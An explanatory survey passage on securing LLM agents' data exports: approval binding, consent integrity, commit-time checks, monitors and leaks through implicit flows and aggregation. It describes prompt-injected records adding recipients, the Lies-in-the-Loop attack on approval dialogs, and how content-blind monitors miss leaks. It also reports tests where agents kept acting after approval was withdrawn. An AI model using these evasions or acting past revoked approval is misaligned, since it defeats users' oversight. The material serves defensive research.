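GAAP goes further by treating every call in part of a program as if it contained the overtime records when the decision to run that part depends on them. It would therefore prompt the manager for permission before sending Bob the shift plan, even though the plan contains no overtime figures. If the manager refuses, the program continues with an error that carries the same label, so that later calls can't reveal the refusal to an outsider. The manager would have to understand from the prompt why sending a harmless document could disclose someone's overtime.

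## Who may approve an export, and does the approval cover what is executed?

When GAAP or APPA blocks a message, a person may still be able to approve it. The data is then protected only if that person has the authority to approve the export and the software sends exactly what they approved.

### Evidence and authority

Suppose the manager tells the agent to send the overtime summary to "Alice in payroll". The agent looks her up in the company directory and finds alice@company.example. One of the records contains a request to send Bob a copy. The manager has already chosen Alice, so the agent needs the directory only to find her address. Adding Bob would widen the grant, and only someone with authority over the export can approve that.

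Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that supports a decision from the authority to make it. A trusted directory can supply evidence about the authorized recipient, and a retrieved document can supply facts for a report, but neither can approve a further disclosure. To apply this distinction, software must record where each piece of information came from and which decisions that source may influence. For example, a company might rely on its directory for addresses but ignore a comment in Alice's entry that Bob should get copies of her mail.

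*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires that every action be traceable to an instruction from an authenticated user. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lets agents read untrusted text but adds a separate authority check for the protected parts of a call, which include fields such as the recipient, any content that the receiving service will interpret, and the decision to make the call. With such a check, an overtime record could affect what the summary says but couldn't add an address to the "To" line.

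The agent can't approve its own request either. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied browsing agents on mock websites that asked visitors to accept or refuse cookies. Such agents may answer without the user's knowledge, so the website receives a consent signal that the user never considered. An approval dialog has the same weakness if the agent can click its buttons. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests requiring authentication for highly sensitive decisions instead of a simple yes or no.

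The manager's authority is also limited, because the employer decides what managers may delegate. The employees who worked the overtime may also have a claim. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent should count when an agent's actions affect people who never dealt with it.

For new recipients, the company could require a second approval from the head of payroll. This helps only if different people control the two approvals. An administrator who can reset both approvers' passwords can send Bob the summary without either of them. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) treat everything under common control as one "trust domain" and look for the smallest groups of domains that can cause an action. In a model of a protocol from Havenlon, the security vendor that employs the researchers, the ordinary route to an action required five domains,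 but a route that replaced a certificate required only three.

### Where the rule comes from

If the manager had to approve every message, the agent would save little work. Many systems therefore use a rule for routine cases and ask only about the rest. The rule can come from several sources:

| Source | Rule for the overtime summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The manager names the summary and Alice | The manager may leave out details |
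| The organisation | Managers may send overtime hours to payroll officers | The rule also permits messages that nobody requested |
| Trusted context | Software derives "send only to Alice" from the request and other trusted material | The software may derive the wrong limits |
| The agent's plan | Software grants the permissions that the plan requires | The plan may require too much |
| Predicted preferences | A model predicts whether the manager would allow the message | The prediction may be wrong |

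Conseca derives its policies from context that designers have marked as trusted, according to Zhou and Zhang. An instruction in an overtime record therefore shouldn't affect the policy. But the policy can still be too permissive, and some attacks in the GAAP tests succeeded against an agent that used Conseca.

MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, without granting ones the plan doesn't use, and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. But if the plan includes uploading the records to an online summarizer, the permissions will allow the upload, so someone still has to decide whether the plan is acceptable. MiniScope is also limited to the permissions that services offer. If the narrowest one available is "send mail", it can't restrict mail to Alice.

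A related system, Task Shield, checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang call this a test of relevance, not an independent grant of authority. Sending Bob a copy might help the task, for instance if he could spot errors in the figures, but the manager hasn't authorized it.

Companies can combine these sources. Janus applies standing rules first, then passes any call they don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. *From Intent to Execution Grant* says that Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but requires a separate approval to widen them. A system like this could limit an agent's exports to Alice without approval, but would need approval to add Bob as a recipient. If it narrowed the permissions by mistake, it would block useful work but release no data.

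### Predicting what the user would allow

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could learn people's choices well enough to make some of these decisions for them. The researchers recruited 205 participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and chose which data it could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. The researchers warned them that the tools receiving the data might be malicious or collect more than they needed.

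Participants' choices depended on the situation, the type of data and how much they cared about privacy. Each person's choices were fairly consistent within a context and often resembled other people's. To use both patterns, Wu and colleagues' prediction model gives a language model examples of the user's earlier decisions and uses collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of similar people. The language model can assess a new type of data from its description, so the developers don't have to retrain the system each time one appears.

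The combined model matched participants' decisions 85.1 percent of the time. Without any history for the user, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests increased it by 10.8 percent. Accuracy was 94.4 percent on high-confidence predictions alone, but the user would have to decide the remaining cases.

At 85.1 percent accuracy, about one decision in seven is wrong. This figure counts wrong refusals and wrong permissions equally, although a wrong refusal may only mean an extra prompt for the user, while a wrong permission can release data that nobody can get back. Even at 94.4 percent, about one decision in 18 is wrong, so an agent that handles many requests a day would make such mistakes regularly.

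Wu and colleagues also found that participants often gave too much or too little permission, so a model that predicts their choices accurately will repeat these mistakes. When the assistant made mistakes, fewer participants were willing to let it apply permissions automatically. The study also concerned people's own data. Even if a model correctly predicted that the manager would share the overtime figures with Bob, the company might not allow the manager to do so.

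The argument for prediction is that the alternative, prompting users, is weak because people who see many prompts may stop reading them, an effect called approval fatigue. tianpan.co (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and attributes this to the same kind of habit that leads people to dismiss cookie banners. The percentage alone doesn't prove approval fatigue, since users who read every prompt would also approve most of them if the agent mostly proposed sensible actions. Researchers would have to find out how many of the approved actions users would have refused if they had read the prompts carefully.

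Users can also reduce prompts by choosing "Always Allow", but that may permit far more than the action they are approving. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) offered narrower permissions that users could reuse. The 16 participants adopted these 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool. The sample is small, but the result suggests that wanting broad permissions isn't the only reason people choose them. For the overtime summary, a useful option might be "always allow this report to go to Alice". A system could use predictions for low-risk data and still ask the manager about every new recipient.

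### When an approval doesn't cover the action

Even if the manager reads the prompt and approves the message to Alice, the software can still send something else. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows this with 17 published security advisories. Each describes a flaw, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor or Claude Code or in the AI assistant OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover the action even though nothing had changed between the two. In the other five, the software still accepted the approval after a change that should have invalidated it.

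| Failure | Overtime example | Published case |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes after the approval | An administrator adds Bob to the payroll address that the manager approved | OpenClaw ran an approved script whose contents had changed |
| The person sees only part of the action | The dialog shows Alice's address but omits Bob's in the Bcc field | Cursor ran a command with arguments that its dialog had hidden |
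| The software reuses the approval too broadly | An approval to send Alice the summary also permits sending it to Bob | OpenClaw applied a standing approval for a file transfer to another machine |
| Someone withdraws permission while the action waits | The manager cancels a message that is already in a queue | OpenClaw ran a queued action after its policy had become stricter |

The 17 advisories show that these failures occur in real products, but not how common they are, because Santos-Grueiro chose only cases that fit this problem and 13 of them concern OpenClaw. Most of the fixes check one additional fact just before the action runs, such as whether the script still matches the approved version.

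Some widely used agent software also leaves a gap between approval and execution. LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and the OpenHands development kit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. In the versions that Santos-Grueiro examined, neither rechecks the approval policy or the outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which would prevent Alice's address from being replaced with Bob's after approval.

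Checking the arguments isn't always enough. If an administrator adds Bob to a shared payroll address after someone approves an email to it, the call stays the same but the email also reaches Bob. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes that people approve the effect of an action. Its system, EffectGuard, does a trial run of risky actions to find out what they would do. A trial run of the email would need to list everyone who receives mail sent to the payroll address, and the system would have to check that list again before sending.

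Withdrawing an approval is difficult because a message may pass through several programs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that an agent may keep acting as if consent still held. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can't tell whether a message went out if the mail service doesn't confirm it. If the agent tries again, Alice may receive two copies, or the second attempt may come after the manager has withdrawn the approval.

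### Showing the person the real action

Many coding agents write the text of their own approval dialogs. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop that exploits this. An attacker who controls the agent, for example through prompt injection, makes it describe a harmful command as harmless or fill the dialog with enough text to push the command out of view. The vendors that received reports of the attack did not consider it a threat their products should resist.

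Weng calls the missing property "consent integrity" and defines it by four conditions. For an action A:

- A trusted program outside the agent observes A and produces the description, R(A), that the person sees.
- R(A) includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go.
- The person sees R(A) and answers through a channel that the agent can't alter or use.
- If the person approves R(A), no other action can run under that approval.

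Banks and hardware wallet makers use a similar approach for payments, showing the transaction details on a trusted screen. This is harder with agents because the trusted program may receive only a low-level command, possibly disguised, and has to work out what it does. If the program can't, Weng's design marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the person. To enforce the last condition, the design ties each approval to a hash of the exact action.

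Weng's prototype analyses commands, describes them and ties approvals to them, but Weng assumed that every action passes through it and that the approval channel is secure. In the main test, the prototype let through without a prompt 10.0 percent of 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It marked 87.0 percent of 28,798 examples of normal commands as uninspectable.

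The prototype therefore prompts almost as often for ordinary commands as for dangerous ones. The details in a prompt could still help distinguish the commands, but a person who sees so many prompts may stop reading them. A longer list of trusted programs would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse pass. Weng presents this trade-off as one the design can adjust but can't avoid.

An email should be easier to describe than a Unix command. A trusted program could decode the final message and show the manager every address in "To", "Cc" and "Bcc", along with the text. Weng didn't test email or check whether people understand an accurate description.

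### A grant for one action

*From Intent to Execution Grant* proposes a fuller procedure called EBL-Core. It covers the steps from the user's request to the point where the action takes effect, and uses a grant that works for only one action. APPA's approvals are similarly limited to a single call. For the overtime summary, EBL-Core's steps would be:

1. Software records the manager's authenticated request as a structured intent, with its purpose, its limits and the details that the agent may fill in.
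2. The agent proposes one complete action. It must give the exact text and Alice's address, since "someone in payroll" would leave a choice open.
3. Software compares the action with the intent.
4. It checks the action against two policies and looks for the evidence they require. A root policy sets limits that nobody can override in day-to-day operation, and an operational policy can only add restrictions.
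5. If every check passes, software records the decision and issues a grant for that exact action.
6. Just before sending, it repeats the checks, sends the message and marks the grant as used.

In steps 3 and 4, software may allow the action only if:

Bound(I, x) ∧ Permit_K(I, x) ∧ Permit_P(I, x) ∧ Status(q) = VALID for every q ∈ Q_K ∪ Q_P

The intent is I, and the proposed action is x. Bound(I, x) means the action stays within the intent. K and P are the root and operational policies, and Q_K and Q_P are the evidence each requires, such as proof that Alice works in payroll. Each check also depends on the time and circumstances. The software refuses the action if required evidence is missing, out of date, contradictory or of unknown status.

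In the paper's example, a company wants to send "beneficiary-alice" up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the agent proposes sending 7,500. The root policy allows up to 10,000 and the operational policy up to 9,000. The evidence shows that Alice is an approved payee, the account has enough money and enough people have approved the payment. Software computes a fingerprint of the whole action and stores it with the grant. If someone replaces Alice with "beneficiary-bob", the fingerprint changes and the grant no longer works.

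Servers need a shared record of each grant's state to ensure that it is used only once. A unique number on each grant isn't enough, because two servers could both accept the same number before either had a record of the other's use. In EBL-Core, a grant starts as "issued" and changes only once, to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". The final checks, the change of state and the action must behave as one indivisible step. If the manager withdraws permission while the message is waiting, the grant becomes "revoked" or "consumed", depending on which change reaches the record first.

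The paper specifies what a grant to disclose data should cover and lists cases for future tests, such as adding fields or switching channels. But the working code covers only financial transfers, so nobody has shown how the code would compare an overtime summary with the manager's intent.

The transfer code gave the expected result in all 34 static tests and all 15 tests of how grants change over time. In each of 100 further trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another revoked it, and no action took place after a revocation.

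The results show that the code follows its specification in these cases, but not how it would work with a real agent or payment service. The same team wrote the code and the separate program that checked its decisions, and the two programs share some functions. The researchers work for Havenlon, which has a commercial interest in such controls, although they say the results don't show that the code is ready for production.

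The indivisible step could be hard to achieve with email. The company's software might mark the grant as used and then fail to connect to the outside mail service. The company would need a sending service that coordinates the grant with delivery, and would have to block other ways to send mail.

### Checking authority at the last moment

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires the service to have one complete justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. The justification must include a valid approval and current versions of any facts the approval depended on. It must also show that required earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled this part of the work.

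The facts that justify an export must all apply to the same version of the text. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of the overtime summary. The agent revises it, and the manager approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval. The approval for version 7 is still valid, and version 8 is the current text. A system that checks separately for a valid approval and a current version finds both, so it sends version 8 even though the approval for that version was withdrawn.

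Santos-Grueiro's condition rules this out:

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

Here x is the action together with the current state of the system, and C is the set of available justifications. At least one justification J must pass every check by itself. If two people have independently approved the message to Alice and one withdraws, the software can still use the other approval. EBL-Core is stricter about changes and requires the software to make the decision again after even a harmless policy update.

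To find out whether agents would notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on simulated services. The instructions stated that the agent could act only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the software withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how often each agent finished the task through an unauthorized action when nothing enforced the rule. Each model had 36 runs per column, except that Claude Fable 5's provider refused some of its runs:

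| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Without a signal, agents often had no way to discover the change, so many of these failures are weak evidence about their judgment. The status tool results are stronger evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models checked it in half their runs or fewer and kept acting without authority. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but an approval can also lapse after the agent's last chance to read a notice.

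The service that performs the action therefore has to check that the approval still holds. In a test with LangChain, agents proposed 28 updates, and the approval or the facts behind it changed before the software ran them, too late for the agents to react. The unmodified software carried out all 28, while a version with the added check refused all 28 in matching runs. This success is partly due to the test's design, because the check and the scoring used the same rule. Agents could still do useful work after a refusal. In a coding test, three models made a total of 12 attempts to publish code after losing permission. The check stopped them all, and in 11 cases the agent then published to a separately approved test site, as instructed.

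An approval service and a mail service may keep separate records, so neither can check and act in a single step. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the mail service consumes when it sends the message. If the manager withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the message can still go out until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but can block legitimate work. In one test with 16 workers sharing a program, almost none of the actions finished within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program and they worked on separate items, more than 95 percent of the actions finished in that time.

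The design also can't undo an earlier disclosure. If a tool sends the summary to an outside server while preparing the message, a check at the final mail service comes too late.

### A mistaken approval

Exact binding ensures that the software carries out the approved action, but it can't correct a mistaken approval. Suppose the directory lists two people called Alice, and the agent chooses the wrong one. The manager sees the full address, doesn't notice the mistake and approves. The software then ties the grant to the wrong Alice, repeats every check and sends her the summary exactly once. *From Intent to Execution Grant* acknowledges this limit with the example of a payment whose recipient was wrong from the start. EBL-Core could detect a later change of recipient, but it would need other evidence to detect the original error.

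The manager can also approve several actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, the manager may have told the agent not to give Bob the overtime figures. On Monday, the agent asks to save the summary in a project folder, and on Friday it asks to share that folder with Bob. Each request may seem reasonable, and each action matches its approval exactly, but Bob can now read the overtime figures in the summary.

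*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a "Cumulative Consent Ledger" for such cases. The ledger tracks where data came from and uses earlier actions to explain the consequence of the next one. On Friday, the manager would see that sharing the folder gives Bob the overtime summary, along with a reminder of the original instruction. The paper reports that its monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe actions agents carried out. In the manager's case, this protection depends on the ledger having recorded Monday's action and, if the manager makes the final decision, on the manager reading the explanation.

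## What can still leak when every check passes?

Data can leak even when the grant names the right recipients, the labels are correct, the manager approves the right message, and the software sends exactly that message. A permitted message can contain more than it should, and an agent's choices can reveal something that no message mentions. Disclosures that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and a recipient can pass the data on.

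### A permitted message with the wrong contents

Suppose the manager's agent also posts the department's total overtime each month on a company noticeboard that Bob reads. Bob is allowed to see the total but not anyone's individual hours. Misled by a planted instruction, the agent posts each employee's hours instead.

DelegateGuard, the reference monitor that compares each action with a grant, would permit this post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor of the same kind would too. Their Proposition 1 has two assumptions:

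- The monitor bases its decision on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but not on what the message says or how much it contains.
- The grant permits a sink that an outsider can observe. Here Bob is the outsider and the noticeboard is the sink.

The argument has four steps:

1. The monitor permits a harmless post, such as "The department worked 340 hours of overtime."
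2. The agent proposes a second post that lists each employee's hours. The holder, purpose, label, operation and sink are the same as before.
3. The monitor bases its decision on the same information in both cases, so it permits the second post.
4. Bob reads the list.

This proves that such a leak is possible, not that agents often cause one. The argument also treats the labels as fixed. If home addresses reliably carried a label outside the grant, the monitor would block posts containing them. The monitor can't distinguish the total from the individual hours because both are labeled "overtime".

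The researchers tried 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. Three succeeded against DelegateGuard, all through public code review comments. In three more workflows with observable sinks, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded. When the researchers treated every legitimate sink as internal, none succeeded. A company can therefore avoid this leak by using a private sink, if the task allows.

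If the sink has to be public, something must check the content. The filter in the DelegateGuard tests could search for a secret marker, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work. Real overtime figures carry no such marker, so a filter for them would probably make more mistakes.

Declassification is more precise. Approved software could calculate the total and insert it into a fixed sentence, so the agent never writes the post. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining grants with declassification and content monitoring, but leave building that combination to future work.

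### What an agent's choices can reveal

Implicit flows can reveal a secret even when every message has proper content. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an agent that arranges a team meeting. The agent may share when the user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose it behaves as follows in two runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
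| Request | Find a time for the meeting | Find a time for the meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Hidden reason for a busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |
| Check of this run alone | Passes | Passes |

Each proposal offers a slot that is free, and neither mentions an interview. But if Bob knows how the agent chooses slots, he can infer from an offer of slot 11 that there is an interview.

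Many rules apply to each run separately. For example, a single message to Bob shows that the agent broke the rule "Send mail only to Alice". A hyperproperty is a rule about a set of runs considered together. The rule that hidden reasons must not affect the offered slot is a hyperproperty, and showing a violation takes two runs.

Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

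low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

- low(t) is the declared purpose and other inputs that aren't sensitive.
- hi(t) is the sensitive context that the agent can read, and D picks out the part that the purpose allows it to use. Here that is which slots are free.
- obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α picks out the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient.

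In words, if the request and the free slots are the same in two runs, the agent must offer the same slots.

Any run satisfies this condition when compared with itself, so every run complies when considered alone. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it detects no violations. Using a more capable model in the monitor wouldn't change this.

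The result matters only if the agent has a choice that the permitted information doesn't settle. If the policy required the agent to offer the earliest free slot, a monitor could check each run separately. Someone also has to specify D and α, which can take considerable judgment. This definition of purpose differs from the planning account, which is based on whether an action helps to achieve the purpose. Pandey and colleagues consider the two complementary but don't combine them.

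Randomness makes leaks harder to detect. An agent that picks a free slot at random may offer different slots in two runs without revealing anything. An auditor would have to compare many runs with different hidden reasons, and would get statistical evidence instead of proof.

To illustrate the theorem, the researchers asked nine language models to judge the agent's actions one at a time in ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each. Eight models never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, did so in 3 of 30 trials, not much more often than judges blocked actions in harmless runs. In every trial, all nine blocked an obvious violation, an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider. When shown matching pairs of runs together, eight models flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. However, the researchers had prepared these pairs, and a monitor in real use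 would need some way to obtain the second run.

Pandey and colleagues also reviewed the published designs of six existing safeguards, including CaMeL and Fides, and found that none compares runs. They did not run the systems.

Real agents may rarely leak this way. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers found no dependence on the hidden reason, though the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent. Their first analysis mistakenly reported a hidden signal because their software counted a word whose phrasing differed between the two conditions, even though the slots offered were the same.

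To detect such leaks, a company can compare runs as they happen, audit samples later, or accept false alarms. A monitor that accepts false alarms could block every proposal an agent makes after reading why the user is busy, but it would stop many harmless ones. Preventing the leak may be easier. If the software gives the agent only the free and busy times, the reasons can't affect its choice, but the agent also can't use them helpfully, for instance to leave a break after a difficult interview.

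### Small disclosures that add up

Suppose that, for another task, the company lets Alice receive overtime totals for groups but not any individual's hours. On Monday, the agent sends her the total for five employees, 62 hours. On Friday, it sends the total for four of them, 50 hours. Alice can subtract to learn that the fifth employee worked 12 hours of overtime.

Proving that each action is permitted doesn't rule out leaks. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that every protected action stays within a limit set by the user, but acknowledges that information may still flow between separately permitted actions.

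The problem also arises when different agents provide the pieces. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes experiments that divided sensitive facts among several agents so that no agent could reveal them alone. An adversary could still infer the facts by combining harmless answers. One defence had each agent consider what the adversary might be trying to learn. This reduced leakage but made the agents noticeably less useful. Having the agents coordinate their responses gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness.

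Limits on each agent's output have the same weakness. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that pass their work along a chain. Each agent i must satisfy:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Each agent has a limit, εᵢ, on how much its output Oᵢ may reveal about its sensitive information Sᵢ, as measured by I. The paper shows that even if every agent meets its own limit, the whole chain can leak significantly more, because later agents reuse and transform earlier outputs.

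Leaks don't necessarily build up evenly. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured disclosures over as many as 20 turns. The total kept growing, but most of the secrets that leaked did so early. Of 86 first-time disclosures through tool channels, 55 occurred in the second or third turn. A system that limits the total therefore has to start counting with the first message.

Counting can work well when the limit is a simple quantity. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the user consented to an agent disclosing only a limited total amount of calendar information. Without a guard, an agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, there were still 20 violations. A guard that tracked the total prevented all violations and blocked no harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit,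 even without a guard.

Recognizing that two totals reveal one person's hours is harder than counting disclosures, because the software would have to work out what Alice can infer from everything she has received, including from other sources. GAAP's disclosure log doesn't solve this, because Stanley and colleagues attach permissions to single data items, not to combinations. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

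Agents can also exceed a shared limit without inferring anything. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a user wants one item and an agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each permitted to buy one. Together, the two can buy two items while each stays within its own limit. Similarly, if an auditor may receive records on at most ten employees, two agents that may each send records on ten can together send records on twenty.

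The agents therefore need a shared counter, and the software must check it and reserve part of the limit in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could find that ten records remain and both could send ten. This is called atomic reservation, and for the auditor it would work as follows:

1. The first agent asks to send ten records. The software confirms that ten remain and reserves them in the same step.
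2. The second agent asks to send ten others. None remain, so the software refuses.
3. The mail service confirms that it delivered the first message, and the software marks the ten records as used.

In general, the software permits a request for n records only if:

used + reserved + n ≤ limit

If the mail service doesn't confirm delivery in step 3, the software should keep the records reserved until it can determine whether the message was delivered, although this can delay legitimate work. If the agent retries with the same identifier, a service that detects duplicates can ignore the second attempt. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a delay by splitting the request or switching to another tool, so the new attempt may not carry the old identifier.

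### After Alice receives the summary

Once Alice has the overtime summary, she can forward it to Bob or use it to decide whom to dismiss. The manager can revoke the agent's permission, but the effect depends on how far the task has progressed. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between reading, storing, submitting and delivering information:

| Progress when the manager revokes permission | What can still prevent disclosure |
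|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the records | Revocation stops it from reading them |
| The agent has stored a copy | Separate controls must restrict how it uses the copy |
| The mail service has accepted the message | Only the mail service can stop delivery |
| Alice has received the message | Nothing can recall the information |

Some controls last longer than the original permission. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent's session keeps a record that the agent has held sensitive data, even after the agent loses access to it. Any sub-agents inherit the record, and an agent can't clear it by asking for a new session. But the record can't track data once the agent passes it to an unrelated person or system.

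If the company runs Alice's mailbox and payroll software, it can extend its checks to them. A monitor there could stop her from forwarding the summary to Bob. The company could also give her a link to the summary instead of a copy, so it can withdraw her access later. But she could still write down the figures or tell Bob what they were. A confidentiality rule and an audit may discourage this.

The surest protection is to send less data. If only three employees' pay is wrong, the agent could send Alice just those three records. She could still misuse them, but she would have no one else's records to forward.

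### Which leaks could better engineering remove?

The two impossibility proofs each apply to a certain kind of monitor, so a different design can avoid them. Other leaks occur because the checks don't cover every action, combination or system.

| Leak | Why it remains | What could remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts individual hours where Bob can read them | Mathematical limit for monitors that ignore content and quantity | Declassification, content checks or a private sink |
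| The offered slot depends on a hidden reason | Mathematical limit for monitors that examine single runs and raise no false alarms | Withholding the reason from the agent, or comparing runs |
| Two agents together exceed a limit | Missing coordination, which engineering can supply | A shared counter with atomic reservation |
| Two totals reveal one person's hours | Incomplete records of what Alice knows | Checking new totals against earlier ones, though Alice may have other sources |
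| Alice forwards or misuses the summary | Her actions are outside the system's control | Sending less, and checks on systems the company runs |

Even a sound rule depends on complete coverage. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. He proves that the system prevents a forbidden outcome under these conditions:

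- The outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list of forbidden pairs.
- The list stays fixed during the session.
- The system checks actions one at a time, so two agents can't complete a forbidden pair simultaneously.

With a complete list, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 percent of attempts succeeded. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test software had misclassified two tools that export data as tools that only write it. With the right classification, an existing rule would have blocked those attacks. Better engineering can correct both kinds of mistake, but only after an administrator finds them.

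The system also starts a new history with each session, so an agent can read data in one session and send it in another. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation. A history that covered several sessions could prevent this if the system could also identify which sessions belong together.

Some combinations of actions are both dangerous and necessary. The manager's request requires the agent to read overtime records and send a message, so a rule against combining the two would need an exception. That exception would allow a message to Bob as well as one to Alice, so a separate check would still have to verify the recipient.
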